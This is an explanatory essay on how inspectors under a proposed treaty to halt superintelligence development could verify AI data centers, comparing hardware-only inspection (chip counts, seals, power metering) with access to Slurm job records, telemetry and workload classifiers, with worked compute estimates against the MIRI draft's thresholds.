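# What inspectors of AI data centers should see: hardware only, or also job records, configurations and firmware

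## What a treaty inspector would be checking in an AI data center

Several proposals for an international treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work, by limiting the computation that goes into AI models. This approach is appealing in practice because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a building full of them is expensive, uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. A state could declare its large data centers to an international inspectorate and promise not to use them for forbidden work, and its rivals would want to check that it was keeping the promise.

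An inspector at a declared facility has to report whether anyone used its chips for prohibited training, perhaps two months earlier. The chips look the same either way, so much depends on what else the inspector may ask for. In a hardware-only inspection, inspectors see chips, racks, cabling, cooling and power systems, but no software or records. A broader inspection adds the logs of past computing jobs, the settings of the cluster, and the firmware, which is the low-level software stored on a device that controls how its hardware behaves. Wider access should make cheating harder to hide, but it also brings a rival's experts closer to commercial and military secrets.

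### From the power supply to the job

The facility's most basic systems are power and cooling. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Fairwater data center near Atlanta, where each rack draws about 140 kilowatts and a closed loop of liquid carries the heat to chillers. Large training jobs make a site's power demand swing up and down, which strains the grid. Microsoft smooths these swings by using software to add extra work in quiet periods and on-site energy storage to mask some of the remaining variation. An honest operator therefore has good reason to smooth its power demand, even though doing so makes electricity meter readings less informative to an inspector.

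After the power supply, an inspector would come to the racks and chips. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the reference design for a cluster that the company sells, puts 72 AI chips in each rack, on 18 trays, with nine trays of switches to connect them. Several separate networks connect the racks. One carries the fast traffic between chips working on the same problem, another carries storage and user traffic, and a third reaches the small management controllers that administrators use to look after the machines. Some networks extend beyond the building. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site by dedicated fiber to a sister site in Wisconsin because the largest training jobs are outgrowing single facilities, so an inspector in one hall may be looking at only part of a job.

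An inspector walking around would see little of the layers above the hardware. The first is the firmware that runs on chips, network cards and management controllers. The next is the cluster configuration, the settings that determine how chips are grouped, networked and made available to jobs. The job scheduler is the layer above that. A user submits a job, which is a program together with a request for some number of chips, and the scheduler finds free chips, starts the program and logs who ran what, where and for how long. NVIDIA's design includes a widely used scheduler called Slurm. The top layer is the jobs themselves, with their code, data and models, which are the subject of a treaty on training.

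Different parties often own different layers. At the data center in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, Crusoe (2025), which is developing the site, announced that it and two investment firms would jointly sponsor construction of six of the eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips inside and OpenAI uses them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers. Nvidia designed the chips. The United States would sign the treaty but is not one of these parties, so it would have to use domestic law to open each layer to foreign inspectors. Ownership is simpler at other facilities. For example, a customer who buys Nvidia's reference cluster owns and manages all of the hardware.

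Ownership matters because it determines who holds the evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that companies renting out computing power could likely tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale, and could measure how much computation the work used, largely from information they already have. This suggests that inspections could feasibly cover more than hardware. But a customer who rents whole machines may run its own scheduler on them and so hold the detailed job records itself. The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the facility, may then know little more than which machines it rented out and when.

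### Training, post-training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the chips run a piece of text through the model (the forward pass), compare the result with the target, work backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjust the parameters. Inference is the use of a finished model. *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025) describes it as the forward pass alone, with no update to the parameters.

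Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Models process text as tokens, which are roughly word fragments. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) counts two FLOP per parameter per token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. Training uses both passes and so takes about six, while inference uses only the forward pass and takes about two. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP. With the same amount of computation, the finished model could produce about 7 trillion tokens for its users.

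Post-training, the further training of a model after its main training run, blurs this division. Much of it is now reinforcement learning: the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) notes that developers use the same software for it as for serving customers, though the pattern of work differs from ordinary serving. In the *Learning-Zone Energy* accounting, a baseline run uses ten FLOP per parameter per token, of which two go to writing, two to scoring and six to the update. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that writing can take up 70% of a run's computing resources when answers are up to 16,000 tokens long. Writing can take a much larger share of the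 resources than of the arithmetic because a chip that is writing text spends much of its time waiting for its memory. For long stretches of a post-training run, then, most of the chips may be doing work close to what they would do for paying users.

An inspector also can't tell from the building what the chips are being used for. Microsoft designed Fairwater so that the same chips could move between main training runs, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production, and Crusoe describes the Abilene buildings as designed for both training and inference. This flexibility is sensible engineering, but it complicates a treaty that restricts one use and permits the other. Such a treaty has to tell the two apart on monitored hardware, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the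 distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

### The rule, and a facility to try it on

What an inspector must verify depends on the treaty's rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text centered on the United States and China. Members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants such a halt, published it in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. It would count all further training of models that existed before the treaty as post-training, so that nobody could substantially improve a powerful old model. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

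The draft also requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format FP16. MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Clusters below the limit are still covered if their chips have enough total memory.

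Some of the treaty's definitions complicate the inspector's work. A training run is any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. The natural reading is that the compute used to write and score attempts counts toward the total. If only the six FLOP of the update counted, an operator could make a baseline post-training run about 1.7 times as large without exceeding the limit. Article II, which contains the definitions, also applies the post-training limit to a run without specifying whether several runs on the same model are added together. An inspector who has established that a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP took place still has to find out what it was for, because the treaty's technical body may authorize larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or medicine. The legality of a monitored run also depends on its techniques, which must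 be on an approved list.

These numbers come from one draft, and Scher and colleagues call them best guesses. The ban would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Negotiators might well settle on a higher threshold, which would make violations larger and easier to find. They might also have to restrict inference. Scher and colleagues left it mostly unrestricted because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, but they accept that models able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference.

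A declared facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed would perform 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. This is a small site by current standards. Epoch AI puts Abilene at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, so the example facility would be about 1% of Abilene's size and need about 8 megawatts. With recent Nvidia chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, it would fill around 55 racks. Nvidia specifies 1.2 megawatts for every eight racks, which also gives about 8 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers down to about this size, so a state would have little to gain by leaving one undeclared.

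| Limit in the MIRI draft | Size of run | Time on the example facility | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts | 10^22 FLOP | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 FLOP | 7 hours | 6 months |
| Ban on all training | 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 5 years |

Both columns of times assume FP16 arithmetic at 40% of peak. For 16 chips, Scher and colleagues assume a faster 8-bit format and 50% of peak, which shortens the times to 7.3 days to reach the monitoring limit and two years to reach the ban. The example facility would also need only about half the time shown if it used 8-bit arithmetic.

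### Capacity, configuration and history

An inspector might want to know three easily confused things about this facility. Capacity is how much arithmetic its chips can perform in a given time. Configuration is how its operator has set it up, for instance whether 5,000 chips form one tightly connected group that could train a large model, or many small groups that serve users. History is the computing the facility has already done.

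To check the ban on training, inspectors have to find out what a data center has done. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities concerns capacity, so counting chips goes a long way toward checking it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs, and adds that inspectors would probably need chips with some form of activity log to detect the runs. The example facility could break the ban in about three days, and so could every larger site that the treaty allows to keep operating, so capacity doesn't show which sites have broken it. Configuration narrows the possibilities, but inspectors see only the settings on the day of the visit, and an operator may have changed them since any banned training took place.

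Determining how a data center is used is much harder than locating it, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes compute accounting, in which the operator declares what its chips did and the inspectorate checks that the declared work is real, that it is permitted, and that it accounts for all the work the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests one form such a check could take, in which the operator names a permitted activity, such as running a particular model, and shows that its chips' activity matches the known pattern for that work.

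Accounts of the example facility's computing would have to be very exact. Under the MIRI draft, states update their register of chips every 90 days, and in that time the facility performs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A training run just large enough to be banned would use about 3% of that, and a post-training run just over its own limit would use about 0.3%. An operator could therefore account truthfully for 87 of the 90 days and still have had time for the banned training run. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for larger work, which occupies thousands of chips for several months. Ten thousand chips working for three months perform roughly thirty times as much computation as the smallest training run the MIRI draft bans. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

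## What an inspection of hardware alone can establish

In a hardware-only inspection, inspectors have to work out from the equipment what the facility could have done since the last visit and, if their instruments are good enough, what it is doing now. The operator gives no account of its computing, and inspectors do not log in to machines, open files or ask which customer used which rack.

### Counting, sealing and tracing

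Inspectors would start by comparing what is in the hall with a register. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires each state to register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its AI chips, and the connections between them. At the example facility, inspectors would need to find about 4,000 physical chips on roughly 1,000 trays, since each recent Nvidia chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before a state moves any chips. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors have overseen its destruction. Otherwise, an operator could falsely report a few hundred failures a year and use the chips elsewhere.

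Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors would add up the site's computing power, confirm that it uses only approved chip models, and look for signs of tampering. Seals and cameras would help monitor the site between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has more than 23,000 seals in place and collects data from over 1,400 cameras. Each seal carries a unique identifier and shows whether anyone has opened it. An inspector could use a similar seal on a rack to check whether anyone had removed chips since the last visit.

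The inspectors' remaining tasks are to trace the power feeds from the site's main supply to the racks, meter them, and confirm that any chips the operator has declared switched off are drawing no current. They have to trace the feeds first, because a meter measures only the load downstream of it, and an untraced feed might supply an undeclared hall.

All of this is fairly low-tech, and MIRI expects inspectors could start almost immediately. By contrast, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the vast majority of the methods it surveys need years of research before anyone could use them.

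### The ceiling on what the chips could have done

Once inspectors have a trustworthy count, they can calculate the most computation that the chips could have performed:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

The inspectors count the chips and look up their peak speed. They have to assume a figure for utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, because they can't see it in the hardware. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP per day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the smallest that the MIRI draft bans, takes about 29,000 H100-days. That is five years for 16 H100s and three days for the example facility, with its 10,000 H100-equivalents.

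An assumption of 40% of peak is reasonable for an ordinary operator, but a ceiling should reflect the most that a determined one could achieve. Under Scher and colleagues' faster assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak, the requirement falls to about 11,700 H100-days.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit at 40% | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
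| 100 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 (example facility) | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
| 1,019,000 (Abilene) | 41 minutes | 17 minutes |

For small clusters, counting the chips is nearly enough to rule out a banned training run. On the faster assumption, a site with fewer than about 130 H100-equivalents could not complete one in the 90 days between updates of the register. An operator could let a run continue for longer, but Scher and colleagues consider two years on 16 chips somewhat impractical, and the model would probably be out of date by the end.

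The draft's limit on post-training is ten times lower. On the faster assumption, 16 H100s would reach it in about 73 days, so a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitoring system could break the post-training ban.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run, though limits on network bandwidth would make this harder. Inspectors would therefore need to add up the chips at every site that might be cooperating. They can sometimes also learn what a site is suited for from the type of chip. Some companies now sell chips specialized for inference, and a hall containing only these would be a poor place to train a model. MIRI thinks a determined state might still manage it, and would prefer chips designed specifically to be incapable of training.

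At a large site, even an accurate chip count can't show whether the operator completed any banned runs. The example facility could have completed about thirty in 90 days at 40% utilization, and inspectors would get the same count whether it had completed thirty or none. The count does show that the chips are still in the building and that nobody is using them somewhere else.

### What a power meter adds

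Chips use much more electricity when they are working, so a meter on the main supply can at least show that a site was mostly idle. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also roughly estimate FLOP from energy use, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) later measured Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that energy per operation varies so much that total energy alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation took place. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can rerun the work that the operator has declared, but this requires the operator's code and records, so the inspection is no longer hardware-only.

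Inspectors could also look at how hard the equipment is running. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes earlier measurements in cloud data centers, which found that training left about 3% of headroom below the hardware's power rating, while inference left about 21%. But a site's power draw also depends on how busy it is and on whether the draw is smoothed to help the grid.

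The pattern of power use over time is more informative. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute in step at high power, then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole building's load rises and falls with it. Inference has no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing. On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is a brief dip in power when the chip adjusts the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step.

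Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could recognize these patterns. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples per second. The chip ran 17 openly available language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads, including sitting idle. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. This is close to the 98.2% that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports for measurements from inside the chip. An external probe has the advantage that the operator's software can't alter its readings.

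A classifier of this kind needs labeled examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that instead records what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The experiment used 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When it ran continuously over a day of test recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

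These results depend entirely on the reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would quickly notice. A recording corrupted by the operator is more dangerous because the monitor can then miss training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors can test the monitor by checking whether it detects a known training run, but this exposes only some of these failures. Inspectors also have to know what work is permitted and watch the operator's chips perform it. The most accurate of these power experiments therefore relies on a declaration from the operator, which a strictly hardware-only inspection would not have. Baker and colleagues likewise use power meters to check that an operator's declared computing adds up to the expected total.

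If every chip at the example facility produced false alarms at the rate Kimpson measured, its 4,000 chips would produce about 11,000 a day. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors would not need to investigate every alarm, because a large training run should set off thousands at once. But both experiments used a single chip, so neither tested how well inspectors could detect a training run this way.

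A meter on the whole facility would avoid the need for thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the once-a-second rhythm of training even as that rhythm speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is easy to do. If a site has equipment to steady its load for the grid, the meter might have to go between that equipment and the chips.

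The main weakness of this result is that the data came from a simulation. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. The detector also responds to any load with a suitable rhythm, even if it isn't training. Servers that only read prompts or a large batch of model evaluations might set it off. An operator can also disguise power signals to some extent, often with a considerable loss of speed or efficiency.

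None of the three studies that looked for training in power data tested reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, because the long periods when the model generates attempts would presumably look like inference on a power meter. The updates in between should still show up, but a five-second recording might easily miss them. The MIRI draft sets its strictest limit on this kind of training.

Even an inspector with a perfect detector of training could not tell whether the training was legal, since the draft allows small runs freely and medium-sized ones with approval. But the detector could improve the ceiling calculation. On the faster assumption, the example facility needs 28 hours of training to reach 10^24 FLOP. If reliable meters had shown the training pattern for only ten hours in the quarter, the inspectors could rule out a banned training run at that site, though not a banned post-training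 run, which needs less than three hours. Power metering would then serve roughly the same purpose at a large site as counting hardware does at a small one, but nobody has yet shown that it can do this at a real facility with an uncooperative operator.

### Whether to stop at the hardware

There is a good case for inspecting only hardware. Equipment is expensive and bulky, so it is harder to fake than a file. Access is simple to define, because a treaty can list the rooms inspectors may enter and the objects they may count. Inspectors who don't examine the software learn few of its secrets. If the evidence leaves room for doubt, the inspectorate can have the chips switched off. Nuclear arms control also offers a precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) points out that it has faced the similar problem of checking national inventories of dual-use items while protecting sensitive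 information.

The claim that equipment is hard to fake became weaker in March 2026, when US prosecutors alleged that people linked to the server maker Supermicro had diverted AI servers to China and filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with replicas. Fortune (2026) reported that the defendants allegedly used thousands of these replicas to fool US Department of Commerce auditors. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment describes two people using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas before an inspection in December 2025. Fortune (2026) noted in a later article that the indictment does not name Supermicro, which has said it is cooperating with law enforcement.

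If the allegations are true, an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can badly miscount chips. The same trick would be harder in a working data center, where a meter on each rack would expose replicas because they draw no power, while a real rack draws well over 100 kilowatts when busy. Cameras also help, and prosecutors say that surveillance footage shows the relabeling. Counting is probably reliable when inspectors combine it with metering, cameras and records of each chip's journey from the factory. It is much less reliable for chips in storage, which a state could most easily move to a secret site.

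Access to hardware is also harder to define than it seems. Inspectors can read 4,000 serial numbers quickly by querying the machines' management controllers, but this requires connecting to the operator's network and trusting its firmware. Reading them directly is slower and means pulling a thousand trays out of liquid-cooled racks that customers are using. A treaty would have to specify which of these methods it allows. It would also have to limit how fast power meters may sample, because at a high enough rate their readings reveal what the chips are doing.

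Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models, and even their parameters. A fast probe on every chip might therefore reveal more secrets to a rival than a bare list of past jobs would. Inspectors may not need such fast probes. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well with only one in every 256 samples, or about 39,000 per second, and the simulated facility meter needed only two per second. Slower meters should reveal less, although neither study measured how much less.

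The MIRI draft suggests that physical access can be more intrusive than access to software, though people often assume the reverse. For sites that matter to national security, it proposes "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" and more automated monitoring. The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which carries a version of the same treaty, explains that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers. Presumably they would object most to foreign experts walking around the hall, who could see the layout, talk to staff or leave a device behind, whereas an automated instrument that both sides have examined cannot.

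There is some historical support for this view. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by treaty partners to each other. An AI inspectorate would be an international institution. A state might reasonably prefer to give it a narrow set of automated records rather than let its inspectors into the building, which is close to the opposite of hardware-only inspection.

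The remaining option is to switch the chips off, which the MIRI draft requires whenever the inspectorate can't get enough assurance from its other methods. Inspectors must then keep verifying that the chips stay off. Hardware-only inspection is very good at this because chips can't compute without power, so inspectors don't need to classify workloads or trust any software. They trace the power feeds, disconnect the racks, seal the switches, and leave a meter and a camera behind.

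The difficulty is the cost. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025, which implies roughly $300 million for the chips in the example facility and over $30 billion for Abilene's computing capacity. A partial shutdown would preserve very little of that value, because inspectors could leave only about 130 of the example facility's 10,000 H100-equivalents running if they had to guarantee by counting alone that it could not complete a banned training run within 90 days.

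A shutdown also cannot show what the chips were used for in the past. If inspectors suspect that an operator trained a forbidden model two months ago, switching off the chips prevents another training run, but any finished model would still exist, and the operator may have copied it elsewhere. An innocent operator cannot disprove the suspicion with its hardware alone.

Scher and colleagues intend shutdown as a last resort, and they also list workload declarations by the operator and reruns of those workloads as methods. Inspectors who could see only the hardware would have to rely on shutdown often. Until someone shows that power monitoring works at full scale, a state that refuses to show inspectors anything except hardware would have to keep nearly all the chips in its large data centers switched off to comply with the draft.

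## What job records and telemetry show about training

Judging by a chip count alone, the operator of the example facility could have completed anywhere from zero to about thirty banned training runs in a quarter. Job records narrow this range by listing each job's owner, chips, and start and end times. Telemetry, meaning automatic measurements of chip activity, shows how hard the chips were working. But the treaty limits the FLOP used in a training run, and inspectors have to estimate that number because neither source contains it. The estimate is difficult even if the operator has recorded everything honestly.

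### What a scheduler records about one job

The manual for Slurm's job history command, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than 100 fields, of which an inspector would need about a dozen. (SchedMD is the company that develops Slurm.) An invented record from the example facility might look like this:

| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48213 | Number of the job |
| User | user17 | Who submitted it |
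| Account | language-team | Project it ran under |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu=1000 | Chips that Slurm allocated to it |
| NodeList | tray[0001-0250] | Machines that hold those chips |
| Start | 2026-10-05T06:00:00 | When it began |
| End | 2026-10-09T06:00:00 | When it stopped |
| State | TIMEOUT | It reached its time limit |
| ExitCode | 0:0 | The program reported no error |
| ConsumedEnergy | 518G | Energy used, in joules |

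This user held a quarter of the facility's 4,000 physical chips for four days. The energy used averages about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which suggests the chips were busy for most of that time. SchedMD cautions that the energy figure is accurate only if no other job shared the machines. Other jobs might end because they finished, the program crashed, a machine failed, or Slurm gave the chips to a more urgent job.

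The record doesn't show whether the job trained anything. Slurm has no field for the model or the kind of work, and users can name their jobs whatever they like. Some of the more sensitive fields hold better clues, such as the full command the user typed to submit the job and the directory it ran in. If the operator has turned on the right setting, Slurm also stores the job's script, which would often identify the model and the data.

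Many companies run chatbots and other long-lived services on a different system, Kubernetes. It records similar facts about each program it starts, including the chips requested, the machine, the start time and the exit code. It is built more for keeping services running than for accounting for finished work, so an operator that wants a long history usually has to copy the records somewhere else. An inference service may also run for months as a single entry while the number of users rises and falls.

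### What telemetry adds

A scheduler records which chips a job held, but a job can hold chips without using them. Nvidia's chips have counters that help show whether they are in use, and software can read these counters without slowing the work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari read nine of them once a second. They measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the chip and its host machine. Nvidia's data center tools can also measure traffic on the direct links between chips and the activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

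An inspector with both job records and telemetry can match each reading to the job assigned to the chip at that moment. If the sample job had left its chips idle all of the second day, telemetry would show it. Matching the two also fills a gap in power metering. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a meter on the whole facility can't show which training run a signal belongs to or how large the run is.

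The GPU utilization counter measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so it can read 100% while the chip runs at a small fraction of its peak arithmetic rate. Tensor-core activity is a better guide to the utilization needed for a FLOP estimate, though it is still inexact.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to measure training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the size of the model. Job records support the hardware method, which takes the formula used to calculate a whole site's compute ceiling and applies it to the chips and hours of a single job.

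The sample job used 1,000 chips for 96 hours, or 96,000 chip-hours, equivalent to about 240,000 H100-hours. That would yield about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP at peak speed, or about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization.

Only the chips and hours in this calculation come from the scheduler. Peak speed depends on the number format that the program used, which Slurm doesn't record. For Nvidia's older A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues list peaks from 19.5 trillion operations per second in a 32-bit format to 624 trillion in an 8-bit one. Utilization is also uncertain. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilization that a given workload could reach on a given cluster as an open research problem.

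For the sample job, 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak would give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while 8-bit arithmetic at 50% would give 8.5 × 10^23. The whole range is below the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training, but above its limit on post-training. The job therefore needed approval if it was the first training of a new model and was illegal if it was further training of an existing one, but inspectors can't tell which it was from the record alone.

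The second method assumes the usual six FLOP per parameter per token. If the operator declares that the job trained a model with 20 billion parameters on 2.85 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 20 billion × 2.85 trillion, or again about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods to verify a developer's figures. The chips might have run less efficiently than the inspector assumed, so a mismatch would not prove that anyone had lied. But the inspector would have reason to ask why a job used three times as many chip-hours as its declared model needed.

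### Adding up the jobs behind one model

The hardest step is deciding which jobs to add together. The sample job stopped at its four-day time limit. Suppose its user had saved the model's parameters and then run two more four-day jobs, each continuing from where the last one stopped. The three jobs together would have performed about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP and broken the ban, although each would have used only about a third of the FLOP limit. No standard Slurm field would link them as parts of one training run. They might share a user and an account, but a busy research team could submit hundreds of unrelated jobs under the same account.

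Restarts can also make a job look smaller than it was. When a machine fails and Slurm puts a job back in the queue, the new attempt gets its own record under the same job number. According to SchedMD, Slurm's history command, sacct, shows only the most recent of these records unless the user asks for duplicates. If the sample job had failed after three days and then run for one more, the default output would show 24,000 chip-hours instead of 96,000. By default, sacct also covers only the cluster where it is run. An inspector who knows the software can avoid both mistakes, but a treaty that only required operators to hand over "the output of sacct" would make them more likely.

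Inspectors also need a rule for work that contributes to a model without changing its parameters. For example, a developer might have an older model write a large amount of text and then train a new model on it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in models that go into use, with specific exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run probably excludes such work. Under the European approach, an inspector would have to connect a training job to an inference job that may have run months earlier under another team's account.

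A simpler check would be to add up the computation used by every job at the site and confirm that the total was below the ban's threshold. This can clear a site with around a hundred chips, but not the example facility, which performs about ten times the threshold in an ordinary month.

A record of the files each job used would help much more. Training jobs periodically save the model's parameters in files called checkpoints, and a job that continues earlier training has to load one. If the operator kept a list of the checkpoints each job read and wrote, inspectors could follow a model from one job to the next. Slurm records how many bytes a job read from storage but not which files they came from, so the list would have to come from storage logs or the software developers use to track experiments. A treaty that required job records but not checkpoint histories would leave out much of what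 inspectors need for attribution.

### Comparing the records with what the chips could do

Inspectors also have to look for chip-hours that no record covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the aim of accounting for chip-hours as showing that too few are left unrecorded for a violation.

The example facility has 10,000 H100-equivalents, which provide 7.2 million H100-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose that the operator's job records account for 80% of them. The missing 1.44 million H100-hours are equivalent to 2,000 H100s, or about 800 of the facility's physical chips, running for the whole month:

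2,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.592 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is twice the ban's threshold, so an operator whose logs account for four-fifths of its computing has not shown that it complied. The table gives the largest share of chip-time that the records could leave unexplained if inspectors were to rule out a violation by this method alone.

| Violation to rule out | 30 days, 16-bit at 40% | 30 days, 8-bit at 50% | 90 days, 16-bit at 40% | 90 days, 8-bit at 50% |
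|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^24 FLOP | 9.8% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Post-training run of 10^23 FLOP | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Frequent checks help only if a run has to fit between two of them. An operator could spread a run over several months and keep each month's gap below the limit, so inspectors would have to carry unexplained time forward from one month to the next. Larger sites are much harder to check. At Abilene, which has about a hundred times as many H100-equivalents, a banned training run would fit into 0.1% of a month's capacity even on the slower assumption.

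A gap of 20% could have innocent causes. Chips break, technicians take machines out of service, and some chips wait idle while Slurm collects enough of them for a large job. Slurm's database can hold separate records of events such as machine downtime, according to an older manual that Debian hosts. Suppose these records accounted for 8% of the month, and power meters showed chips sitting idle for a further 7%. The remaining 5% would amount to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too little for a banned training run but five times the limit on post-training.

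The distribution of unrecorded chip-hours matters as well as the total. If 800 neighboring chips have no records for a month, someone could have used them to train a model. The same number of chip-hours, scattered across the facility in ten-minute gaps between jobs, would be much less useful for training. Inspectors could reasonably tolerate a larger total if most of it were in short gaps, although no one seems to have worked out how much larger.

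### Recognizing training from telemetry

Even records that accounted for all of the facility's time would not show that the operator had described each job correctly. For example, an inspector might see a job called "serving" that held 1,000 chips for a month and want to know whether it was serving users.

Researchers have used such measurements to identify what computers are running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 study that used processor counters to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining. Kimpson cites studies from 2020 to 2024 in which researchers identified programs on supercomputers by their power use, but assumed that nobody was trying to hide anything.

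The 2026 experiment by Rahman and Tajdari is much closer to what a treaty would need. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as graphics, scientific computing and idling. Nearly half of the training runs were deliberately designed to look like something else. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, labeled 30-second windows of telemetry as training or not. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on runs that were not in its training data.

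The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. When the researchers built it without data from one chip model and then tested it on that model, its accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%. An inspectorate could therefore plausibly build one classifier and use it at many sites, including some with chips missing from the classifier's data.

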